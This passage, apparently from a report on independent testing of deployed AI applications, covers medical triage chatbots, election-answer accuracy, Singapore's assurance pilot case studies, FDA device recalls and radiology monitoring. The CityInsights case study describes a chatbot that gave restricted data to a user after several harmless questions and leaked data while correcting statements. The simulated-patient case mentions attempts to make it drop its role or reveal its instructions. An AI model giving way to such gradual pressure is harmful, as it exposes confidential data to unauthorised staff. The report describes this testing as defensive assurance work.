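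The TV guide had the opposite pattern, with 3.58 from annotators and 5.00 from testers. The testers reported no spoilers but gave it middling marks for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. An application can avoid spoilers by saying very little, and would then score well on a test that checked only for spoilers. This supports the view of NIST's Mark Przybocki, quoted in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, that human testers can reveal previously unknown effects.

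The pilot is too small to support much more. Annotators examined 508 dialogues, an average of fewer than 25 for each application and method even if every application did only one task. All the questionnaire scores from the field tests of the travel planner and TV guide fall exactly on the steps of the rating scales, as they would if very few people had answered. In 111 of 964 risk assessments, the annotator could not tell whether the application had broken a rule. The published scores have no margins of error, though NIST plans to measure uncertainty.

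NIST also warns that comparing the columns is not meaningful, because each combines a different application with a different task. The scores therefore don't show that the travel planner is safer than the meal planner. A buyer could not treat them as a certificate either, because NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using the programme for oversight or certification. NIST planned a much larger full evaluation, and in September 2026 it published a manual for planning evaluations of this type.

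### Triage by ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health product, in January 2026. A month later, researchers in New York published an evaluation of its triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls this the product's first independent safety evaluation.

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, for 960 answers. The versions varied details such as the patient's race and gender, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical chatbots, ChatGPT Health also recommended too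 much care in 65% of the cases that patients could have managed at home.

The 52% figure comes from too few cases to be read as a general rate of missed emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found that only four of the 60 cases had the emergency department as their sole correct answer. Two were asthma attacks and two were diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each was tested in 16 versions, and 33 of the 64 answers were not urgent enough. ChatGPT Health got one of the four wrong in the basic version. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) adds that ChatGPT Health correctly identified classic emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis.

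The answer format may also have affected the results. Ramaswamy and colleagues made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the effect of the format on other models, because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. They gave each of five models an asthma case 25 times in each format, changing only the form of the answer. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care four times when it had to choose a letter and all 25 times when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

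This looked like a strong case against forced letters until the same researchers ran the original 60 cases through six models.

| Format, on the four emergency cases | Advice not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Original wording, forced letter | 17% |
| Patient-style wording, forced letter | 21% |
| Patient-style wording, free answer | 50% |

The free answers looked worst here. In every one that counted as an error, the model had told the patient to be seen the same day. The scale had no such option, so the judges (GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both among the six models tested) put the advice under "within 24 to 48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". Also, 60% of the free answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. The test stopped after one reply, though a real conversation would have continued.

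Neither format therefore gives a trustworthy error rate for people using ChatGPT Health. The product could still be unsafe, because advice to seek care the same day may mean too long a wait for someone whose breathing is failing. When a clinician reviewed a deliberately difficult sample of 23 answers from the other models, three did not seem clinically safe.

A more useful finding is that when a friend or relative played down the symptoms in a borderline case, the odds of a changed recommendation were nearly 12 times higher, and most changes were towards less urgent care. The uncertainty is large (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), but even the low end is a substantial effect. Fraile Navarro and colleagues saw something similar in Claude Opus 4.6, whose advice on the asthma case varied most when the message played down the symptoms. Families often make such remarks, but a tidy exam case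 would leave them out.

epocrates also reports that the product's crisis messages appeared inconsistently when patients described suicidal thoughts. If OpenAI's own tests had not shown these faults, then academics caught them, but only after the product had reached the public.

### Seven chatbots on American voting rules

Election information is a demanding test of local knowledge because the rules differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) gives this as a reason to test chatbots on local procedures. A model may understand American elections well and still give a voter an outdated deadline.

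Before the November 2026 midterms, a nonprofit commissioned the consultancy Dewey Digital to question seven chatbots and AI search tools about 63 close races. The testers used the exact wording of common Google searches and had collected 151,872 answers by late October. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of a sample of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9%, the mistake could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

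The products varied widely around this average. Claude was wrong or outdated in about one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If all seven products gave equal numbers of answers, the other four averaged about 7%. In Spanish, 32% of voting questions produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that Anthropic objected that part of the test used the developer interface, which companies use to build their own products, and that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface. Anthropic's objection is sound in principle, because voters use the finished application and a test without its safeguards can make it look worse. Comparing the two interfaces, as the nonprofit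 did, is the right response, and fifty questions through each would usually be enough to distinguish an error rate of one in three from one in ten.

The same dispute arose in 2024. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) describes a test in which election officials helped rate AI models' answers, and the raters judged 51% of the answers inaccurate. According to VOA, Meta replied that its public product would have given more accurate answers than the developer interface did. Testers could avoid this argument by using the public product, but developer interfaces make it much easier to ask thousands of questions. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that barriers to data access greatly restricted its study of chatbots other than Copilot.

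AlgorithmWatch says its research substantially improved Copilot's safeguards against German election misinformation in 2024, and Microsoft told NPR that it has improved Copilot's election answers since the 2026 test. These are among the few cases in which outsiders tested a consumer chatbot and the company then reported a fix. But Copilot was criticized twice in two years, which suggests that a fix for one election may not last until the next.

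By 20 October 2026, OpenAI had instead connected ChatGPT to data from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles voting rules with state and local officials (OpenAI, *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026). OpenAI had planned this before the nonprofit published its October results, so it wasn't a response to them. This repairs the application, so testing the underlying model would not show whether it works.

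Error rates from different election tests are hard to compare. In May 2026, the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' election answers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The nonprofit found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all its questions. Different questions and stricter marking could account for much of this gap. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked to see Forum AI's data, which is a fair request because the error rate depends so heavily on the method.

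Besides accurate answers, voters need a way to check them. States United's *AI and Elections* describes a test of ChatGPT and Google's AI that had an early sample of 497 responses in six states. The answers had become more accurate, but the products directed voters to official state websites less than half the time. Without an official link, a voter has no easy way to notice that an answer is outdated.

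Some failures could not have appeared in any test before release. On 20 October 2026, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated survey data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that the firm's figures had already reached AI answers about 15 races. Major poll aggregators, including The New York Times, had used them too. The fake polls only started in June, so a developer that had tested its model in the spring would have learned nothing about them.

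### Whether developers can run these tests themselves

Developers already pay doctors to write realistic tests, so they could argue that outsiders add little. OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known example. Its 5,000 conversations cover far more situations than the ten Oxford scenarios or the four emergencies behind the ChatGPT Health headline. A model earns points for asking about missing information and for sending people to emergency care when they need it. Its successor, HealthBench Professional, focuses on clinicians' work.

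But HealthBench gives the model a fixed conversation and marks its next reply, so it doesn't test what a user would decide to do after reading that reply. In the Oxford trial, the largest loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, and a benchmark that ends with the reply can give full credit for many of those conversations. HealthBench can penalise a reply that doctors consider confusing, but doctors are less likely to be confused than ordinary users.

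Microsoft has gone further in testing how an AI gathers information. In October 2026 it published a study in *Science* in which its system, MAI-DxO, worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares the results with those of generalist physicians who had reference materials.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
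| Very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

This is impressive, and it partly answers the objection that medical tests give the model a complete history. It does not cover patients who misunderstand a question, forget a symptom or ignore the advice. It also compares the AI with physicians working separately, so it can't show what happens when a physician uses the AI. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

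Developers also use sector experts to test consumer chatbots. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) draws on clinician ratings that Microsoft collected as part of its standard product development. As the title indicates, each chatbot answered a single message. This design can compare many products on the same dangerous situations, but it leaves out follow-up questions, which may be critical to a worried person's safety.

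Developers can also test with real users. They know more than any outsider about how people use their products, and they can fix a fault as soon as they find it. Outsiders have an advantage when the results may be embarrassing or when a comparison includes rival companies, and local experts know which rules have changed. It would be sensible for developers to run user trials before release and for an independent group to choose the scenarios and publish the results. Cost is a weak reason not to do this. The 1,298 participants in the Oxford trial received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. The doctors' time and the software would add to that, but a company that trains frontier models could still afford it.

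## Pilot programmes that pair outside testers with working applications

Outsiders can test a consumer chatbot by opening an account, but they can test a hospital's internal software only if the hospital gives them access. Since 2025, Singapore has arranged this kind of access by pairing organisations that use AI applications with firms that specialise in testing them. The programme has produced detailed accounts of how to test applications, but very few figures on how often applications fail.

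### Singapore's pilot and Sandbox

The Global AI Assurance Pilot began in February 2025. By May, AI Verify Foundation and its parent, the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, had matched 17 deployers with 16 testing firms. The participants came from ten industries and nine places, including Singapore. AI Verify Foundation accepted only applications that were live or about to go live, and required testers from outside the organisation that built or used the application. Testers examined how the software behaved, not whether the deployer had followed the right procedures.

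Twelve of the applications were for staff and five were for the public. AI Verify Foundation (2025) counts 15 that summarised text and 10 that held conversations, with some doing both. In 12 cases, the AI's output went to a person before it was used.

A permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation offers guidance and introductions but runs no tests itself. Under the terms in its *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), results stay confidential between deployer and tester, regulators may observe unless the participant objects, and nobody receives a certificate. Testing takes up to three months. By May 2026 the two programmes had covered 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026).

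### How testers built their tests

The deployer and tester first decide which failures matter. When Dynamo AI tested a customer service chatbot for Fourtitude, it checked for common risks, such as invented facts, and for offensive answers about religion, race, politics and royalty. The two companies concluded that a deployer cannot copy guardrails, the filters that block unsuitable questions or answers, from one setting to another (AI Verify Foundation, *AI Assurance*, 2025).

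The tester then needs test data. According to AI Verify Foundation, pilot participants rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content. A test of CheckMate, a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that checks suspicious messages, helps explain why. The British firm Advai began with 400 prompts from public datasets and 50 of its own. Its experts then wrote another 386, and a language model generated 380 variations. According to AI Verify Foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker Using Agentic Workflow* (2025), Advai found the benchmarks useful as a first look but a weak indicator of overall robustness. A successful scam message has to fool both CheckMate and the person who received it, and a standard set of attacks on language models tests only whether it fools CheckMate.

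The benchmarks were an even worse fit for AGILTrust, a tool from the engineering group ST Engineering that predicts how people will react to news and other media. Most safety benchmarks test for overt harm, but ST Engineering wanted to know whether the tool's analysis was neutral and well reasoned. The tool also has to discuss disturbing news to do its job. The testing firm AIDX therefore placed its prompts inside imitation news transcripts and graded the analysis against ST Engineering's definitions of bias, alarmism and playing down risks (AI Verify Foundation's *AGILTrust*).

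Some testers had to invent records because they had no real ones. FinMate, made by the software company Tookitaki, helps bank investigators deal with money-laundering alerts. Resaro tested FinMate's written summaries on 400 synthetic samples, including 100 in Mandarin and 100 with deliberate defects such as negative ages, and asked its chatbot 300 questions (AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025)). The tester always knows the right answer with invented records, but they contain only the defects that somebody thought to include. Resaro also ran the test in Tookitaki's own environment, so the results are weak evidence of how FinMate would perform on a particular bank's data.

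Expert knowledge also matters in testing. After testing a legal research tool for the Singapore Academy of Law, Resaro warned that general methods for generating test questions overlook newer decisions that supersede older cases (*Grounding Legal Research*). A tester who overlooked such a decision could mark a correct answer wrong.

### AI judges and what their scores can hide

Someone must then mark the answers, but people can't read tens of thousands of them. Human review and AI judges were the two most common methods in the pilot. Guardrails AI simulated about 100 conversations per topic with AskMax, the chatbot that answers travellers' questions at Singapore's Changi Airport, and used automated judges to mark the replies. One judge split each reply into claims and checked them against the airport's information, while two others looked for toxic language and unnecessary refusals. Guardrails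 AI adjusted the judges over three or four rounds to match the airport's criteria, and people then checked a sample from every topic (AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025)).

The procedure is sensible, but the case study gives no figure for how often the judges and the human reviewers agreed. The first judge will also pass a reply that repeats an error in the airport's information, such as a closed shop listed as open.

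Even if every judgement is correct, a single score can hide serious failures, as in the UC Davis scribe pilot. AIDX tested a public health chatbot run by Synapxe, Singapore's health technology agency, and scored its replies to inappropriate requests from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (a refusal that safely redirects the user). AI Verify Foundation's *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant* (2025) cautions that a score of 4.9 could conceal critical risks. If the score is a simple average, 4.9 could mean that 97.5% of replies scored 5 and 2.5% scored 1. In a test of 500 cases, 12 or 13 replies would then have complied fully with an inappropriate request.

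### Colonoscopy summaries at a hospital

Testers can sometimes avoid AI judges by checking intermediate steps. Changi General Hospital in Singapore built an application that reads colonoscopy and tissue reports and uses American guidelines to recommend when the patient should have the next examination. The hospital wanted to eventually use it without a person verifying every summary.

SoftServe, a consultancy, tested the application on about 100 anonymised past reports for which experts had supplied the correct answers. It had the application list eight key facts from each report, such as the number and size of polyps, and compared these facts and the application's recommendations with the experts' answers. It also wrote the guidelines as computer rules to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts (AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025)).

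The application sometimes got a fact wrong but still made the right recommendation. This can happen when several findings each justify the same recommendation. If a patient has many polyps and one is large, the software might misread the size and still recommend an early return. Testing only the final recommendation would miss this error, yet the same misreading could delay the examination of a patient whose only warning sign is one large polyp.

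The test also had faults. SoftServe's rules left out some unusual cases. The case study adds that extracting one fact at a time seemed significantly more accurate than extracting all eight at once, but it describes the facts extracted one at a time as the reference answers, which would make that method almost certain to score higher.

The hospital and SoftServe kept the error rates confidential. The case study proposes improvements, such as showing the sentence behind each fact so that a doctor can check it quickly, but does not report that the hospital made them. By the rule of three, even a test with no errors in 100 reports would have been consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%. The case study suggests that predicting real-world accuracy might take 1,000 examples, which would lower that limit to 0.3% if there were no errors. A hospital needs the larger test if it plans to stop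 checking every summary.

### A property group's internal chatbot

City Developments Limited, a Singaporean property group, has a chatbot called CityInsights that answers managers' questions about sales, leases, hotels and finances. Each employee should get answers only from the areas their role covers. Before launch, Knovel Engineering tested this restriction with seven accounts, four areas of data and about 1,000 interactions (AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights*).

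The chatbot generally blocked direct attempts to get restricted data. It also refused an indirect request made at the start of a session, but complied with the same request after the tester had asked several legitimate questions. It also sometimes revealed restricted information by correcting a partly wrong statement.

A general model evaluation could not have found this fault in the application, because the model on its own has no list of which CDL managers may see a hotel's revenue. Such an evaluation might still have shown CDL that chatbots can give in to users over a long conversation.

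Knovel also found that rewording a question could change the answer. Some replies gave a value as "unknown" when the company's data contained it, which is a clear failure. The case study's other example is weaker. The chatbot gave the average remaining lease at one property as 0.02 years and then as 0.0177 years, which the case study calls more than a rounding difference, although 0.0177 rounds to 0.02.

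After fixes, a second round of tests confirmed that the chatbot enforced the permissions and gave consistent numbers. But it now refused to explain how it reached its answers, though it had explained them properly before. A manager who doubted a figure could no longer find out from the chatbot which database it came from.

An outside tester found a serious fault before launch, and it was fixed. CDL and Knovel have not published how many of the 1,000 interactions failed, so other companies can't tell whether it took one attempt or hundreds to cause the leak.

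### A simulated patient for medical students

The medical school at Singapore's Nanyang Technological University uses a voice chatbot that plays a patient, so that students can practise gathering information and showing empathy. Knovel asked it the same 29 clinical questions in a warm, a neutral and a curt voice, in both English and Chinese. The speaker's tone did not change how the simulated patient behaved (AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)*).

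This is a serious limitation in a tool for teaching empathy, because a student who snaps at the patient gets the same response as one who is kind. Testers running a general safety evaluation would have no reason to count it as a failure.

The test for bias is less convincing. The school worried that the chatbot might understand some accents less well than others, but the published bias test varied the speaker's tone instead and checked whether the chatbot behaved consistently. A chatbot that ignored tone could pass this test and still be a poor training patient.

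The school spent about a week discussing the requirements and improving the chatbot. When retested, the chatbot was better at resisting attempts to make it drop its role or reveal its instructions, but its handling of the two languages had become less stable. As with CityInsights, the fixes had caused a new fault, which the school would have missed without a second round of testing.

### Few published failure rates

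AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 30 case studies, 17 from 2025 and 13 from 2026. At least eight of the 30 include no failure rate.

| Application | Test material | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy summaries | About 100 reports | About 30 hours |
| AskMax (attacks only) | About 27,000 prompts | About 100 hours, plus a week for the chatbot's developer |
| CheckMate | 1,216 prompts | 137 hours (tester only) |
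| FinMate | 400 summaries, 300 questions | About 150 hours |
| HealthHub | About 1,250 test cases | 17 days |
| CityInsights | About 1,000 interactions | About 290 hours |
| Simulated patient | 29 questions in three tones and two languages, plus attacks | 30 days, plus about a week for the school |
| AGILTrust | Number of cases not given | 47 days |

Of these eight, only the CityInsights and simulated patient studies describe specific faults and what happened after the fixes. The other six mainly offer lessons about method, with a few general findings, such as Advai's conclusion that CheckMate resisted various attacks.

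The Sandbox's rules make this likely to continue. Participants must publish their methods, difficulties and costs, but not their results. The foundation doesn't receive the results unless a participant asks to share them, so it cannot compile even anonymous statistics. Ontario's Auditor General published how many of 20 unnamed AI scribes made each type of error, and NIST published risk scores from its ARIA 0.1 pilot. Singapore could ask for similar figures without identifying participants.

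A company may agree to a harder test if the results stay private, and publishing a detailed account of a successful attack could help other attackers. These are good reasons to withhold the wording of an attack, but they hardly justify withholding the number of wrong polyp counts in 100 reports.

Cost is a less plausible obstacle to testing. Resaro and Tookitaki put the direct computing costs of testing FinMate at about 290 Singapore dollars, with some of the model use free. Most of the expense is people's time, and a bank or a large hospital can afford the amounts in the table.

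### Programmes in Britain and the United States

The AI Airlock, run by Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), gives the regulator a much larger role. Makers of AI medical products work with the agency on questions that existing rules don't settle. In one project, Philips Healthcare examined how to generate and validate synthetic data, using its AutoImpression software for radiology reports (MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*).

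The Airlock's testing is less independent than that of Singapore's programme. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the agency helped shape the hypotheses and advised on testing in the second phase, but the participating companies ran all the tests and analysed the results. Good results reported this way deserve more caution than failures, which would be credible because a company has no reason to invent them.

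The Airlock's findings have a clearer route to policy than those from Singapore's Sandbox. MHRA's *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report* states that the Airlock's findings will inform a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare. The Sandbox collects lessons for future testing standards, but deployers can exclude regulators from their own tests.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises banks and other financial firms, has a programme called AI Live Testing for systems that firms are ready to use in real markets. Live use can reveal how customers respond to an AI's advice, which Resaro could not learn from invented money-laundering records. Live use also exposes those customers to any failure, so firms still need to test the system thoroughly first.

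The American efforts are smaller. NIH and MITRE ran exploratory pilots on real research projects to find out what makes AI assurance difficult. In its summary, NIH reports that researchers lacked standard methods and spent time on tools they had built themselves, but it does not identify a failure in any particular AI system. The pilots support NIH's case for shared benchmarks and guidance, though they are not evidence that an assurance lab catches faults that developers miss.

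The American Heart Association's lab with Dandelion Health is closer to the usual kind of assurance lab. It focuses on AI for heart disease. Dandelion holds patient data from several health systems, which the lab could use for external validation, but not to study how doctors use a model's predictions.

### Volunteers and commercial interests

Deployers volunteer for Singapore's programme and help choose what to test, so weak applications may be missing, as in the eye-screening comparisons. The Sandbox also favours applications that add to the foundation's knowledge. Even if every participant published its failure rate, the average would not be a reliable estimate for AI applications in general.

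Three deployers (Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude and the technology company NCS) took part in both 2025 and 2026, each with a different tester the second time. They presumably found the first test worthwhile, which is modest evidence that outside testing is useful to organisations that pay attention to it.

Testers have commercial interests too. The Sandbox's rules let them seek paid work through it, particularly if they have already done one free test. Guardrails AI, which tested AskMax, also makes a widely used set of guardrails. Such a firm gains from finding problems that its product can fix, but also has reason not to offend a potential customer.

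For CityInsights, Knovel's reported 240 hours covered remediation as well as both rounds of testing, so Knovel may have helped fix the faults and then judged whether the fixes worked. In its favour, it did report that the chatbot's explanations had got worse. The testing for AGILTrust was more independent, because AIDX compared guardrails from two other companies, Amazon and Virtue AI. But ST Engineering and AIDX have not published which company's guardrails did better, the result other buyers could use most directly.

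In May 2026 Singapore announced a programme to accredit AI testers, which pilot participants had requested. Six firms had already shown interest, and they had worked on 19 of the 30 published cases. Accreditation could help deployers avoid incompetent testers. Participants also wanted standards under which two testers would reach the same result on the same system (AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*). AskMax had two testers, but we can't use their results to check for such agreement because one tested whether attacks could make the system produce harmful content and the other looked mainly for invented facts and needless refusals.

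### The missing comparison with general tests

To show that a pilot caught something new, the tester would need to know what the model developer's evaluations had already found. The AskMax case comes closest to meeting this requirement. Its other tester, PRISM Eval, sent about 27,000 hostile prompts and compared AskMax's resistance with that of general models on its own leaderboard. According to the case study, which publishes no scores, this comparison has limits because AskMax combines a model with filters and airport information. Advai's benchmark run on CheckMate is a different comparison because it applied general tests to the finished application, not to the model inside it.

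A better design would run the same prompts on the application and on its underlying model. Suppose the application fails on 20 of 500 prompts. If the model alone fails on 18 of those 20, a general evaluation with similar prompts could have found most of these failures. If the model fails on only two, the other 18 failures probably come from how the deployer built the application. The tester already has the prompts and marking criteria, so for most chatbots the second run would add little cost.

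## Observations and surveys of deployed systems

After launch, failures become known through complaints, reports to regulators, recalls and any monitoring the deployer does. The longest public record of such failures covers medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

The FDA had authorised about 950 AI-enabled devices by August 2024. Nearly all of them went through the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that a device is equivalent to one already on sale, but not to test it prospectively on patients. Of the AI devices that have clinical studies, only 2.4% have data from a randomised trial, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

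Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched the 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) in 182 recall events. Of these events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. A recall does not always take a device out of use, since a manufacturer can sometimes fix it with a software update.

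First recalls also came early. Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of devices had a recall within a year, which would be about 32 devices, or roughly half of the 60 recalled devices. This estimate counts each device once, whereas the 43% could reflect a few devices with many recall events each.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a slightly different list and counted 43 recalled devices out of 903, with a median of 458 days between authorisation and recall. That is well below the 60 counted by Lee and colleagues, although the two studies covered nearly the same devices. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm Lee and colleagues' numbers. Both counts are best treated as approximate.

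Ren and colleagues also recorded whether the public documents for each device reported a clinical performance study.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Of the 43 recalled devices, 30 (70%) had no reported study. Documentation for the other 13 was thin and included details of the study's design for only four of them, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025).

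These two studies do not establish that better testing would have prevented most of these recalls. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times higher for devices without reported validation, after adjusting for type of company, year and specialty. In the other study, the link mostly disappeared after adjustment. Devices missing information about a clinical study had a 39% higher rate of recall, but the 95% credible interval ran from 16% lower to 3.5 times as high. That study may have adjusted for too much, because its model also included problems reported after release. If poor validation leads to problems and the problems lead to a recall, adjusting for the problems hides part of the effect.

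Hardware was a much stronger predictor of recall. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with equipment and 2.1% of software-only devices. Some of these recalls presumably had nothing to do with AI. In Lee and colleagues' data, 109 of the 182 events involved diagnostic or measurement errors, which external validation might have found. It would not have found the physical or biochemical hazards involved in other events.

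Neither study shows who discovered the faults. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's adverse-event reports and safety notices from 18 European countries for earlier warnings, and found none for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The manufacturers may have found those faults themselves, or learned of them from user complaints that never led to a public report. Among the recalled devices that did have reports, the most common problem was people using the device in ways the manufacturer had not expected (12 devices), followed by software faults (11). A test without users would have little chance of finding unexpected uses.

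### Adverse-event reports and what they leave out

Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. The reports go into a database called MAUDE. Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined 823 AI devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 (*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, 2025).

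Two types of product, a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the 943 reports. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but this is inconsistent with their own table, in which the four largest product categories account for 82%. Either way, most AI devices have few reports or none.

That could mean that most of the devices are safe, but the database is a poor basis for saying so because some failures are unlikely to be reported. If a triage tool gives useless advice, doctors will probably start ignoring it, and few will think of that as a malfunction to report. Poor calibration also goes unreported, because one patient's result cannot prove that a predicted risk was wrong.

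Serious events can go unreported too. If staff report one harmful event in 20, a device that has harmed 20 patients has a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of having no reports of harm. The one-in-20 rate is illustrative, because nobody knows the true rate for AI devices.

The reports are hard to compare because nobody records how often each device is used. The glucose monitor has 275 reports, and in some of them users admitted mistakes such as using expired test strips. A system for monitoring patients' heart rates remotely has only two, but in both it failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. If the glucose monitor had been used 10 million times and the heart rate system 10,000 times, the glucose monitor would have one report per 36,000 uses and the heart rate system one per 5,000. The lack of usage data also affects the recall studies. Publicly traded companies made 53% of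 the AI devices and accounted for 92% of recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too fast, but if public companies also sell far more units, more customers could notice a fault.

Causation is also uncertain. Two of the 943 reports describe deaths. In both, the family contacted the company about a user of the glucose monitor who had died, with no indication that the monitor was responsible. In another case, a heart scan analysis came back negative and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer reported an injury and then traced the error to one of its analysts, not the software. Whether this counts as an AI failure depends on whether the analyst is considered part of the system. A hospital that buys the whole service gets a wrong result whether the analyst or the software made the error.

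The database has particularly poor information on who finds failures and where. All 943 reports omit the location of the event, and at least 610 omit whether the person reporting was a health professional. Researchers therefore cannot use them to check whether a device fails more often in small hospitals, for example.

Databases can overstate harm too. The OECD's AI-generated entry *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* classifies the Ontario Auditor General's findings as an incident with realised harm, although the auditors reported no case of a scribe's note harming a patient. Counts of such entries partly reflect news coverage.

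*From model failure to system harm* (2026) finds no single estimate in the literature of harm per use of healthcare AI. The review cites an analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, 16% of which described actual harm. People are more likely to report failures that cause harm, so this figure is not the share of all failures that do. Recall and adverse-event data can show that a type of failure happens, but not how common it is. A lack of recalls or reports is therefore very weak evidence of safety.

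### Shared monitoring in radiology

Hospitals can look for failures without waiting for complaints. But only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to a review that Dolin and colleagues cite. NIST held three workshops on monitoring in 2025 and found that validated methods and common terms were still at an early stage. The FDA cannot assess how models perform after it authorises them, and the Coalition for Health AI plans to add monitoring results to its registry of model cards (Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*).

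The American College of Radiology (ACR), the professional body for American radiologists, runs a shared monitoring service called Assess-AI. The ACR calls it a registry, and it holds results from daily practice rather than model cards. It covers at least a dozen uses of imaging AI, including the detection of brain bleeds, collapsed lungs and broken necks (American College of Radiology).

According to the *Assess-AI FAQs* of the American College of Radiology (ACR), a hospital sends Assess-AI the AI's result for each scan, the text of the radiologist's report, the patient's demographic details, and technical data such as the scanner and its settings. The hospital removes identifying details other than the date of the scan. A commercial language model then reads the report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist found a brain bleed. The ACR calls this answer a "surrogate ground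 truth" because no radiologist has checked it. Assess-AI compares the answer with the AI's result and calculates the concordance rate, the share of scans on which the two agree.

Each month, the hospital gets an updated dashboard that compares its concordance rate for a given algorithm with the national rate. The hospital can also compare itself with similar facilities. If disagreements increase, staff can re-identify the scans within the hospital's network and review the image, the report and the AI's output together. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) describes no automatic alerts. In *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026) advise hospitals to set their own thresholds for starting a review, so failures are noticed only if hospital staff monitor the results.

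The design helps catch local faults that a central lab tends to miss. If an algorithm does badly on one make of scanner, as the mammography AI did on the Philips machine in Switzerland, a hospital can sort its disagreements by scanner and see the pattern. The national comparison helps the hospital judge whether its disagreement rate is unusual. The comparison does not help with a fault that affects every hospital equally, because every hospital then looks normal.

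Concordance can also hide a dangerous drop in sensitivity. Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 head scans through an AI, and 50 show a bleed. If the AI finds 45 of the bleeds and correctly clears 912 of the other 950 scans, it agrees with an accurate radiologist 95.7% of the time. If its sensitivity then falls to 50%, it finds only 25 bleeds, but concordance falls just two percentage points, to 93.7%, which is easy to dismiss. Hospitals should therefore look separately at the scans on which the radiologist reported the condition, which the dashboard's case lists should allow.

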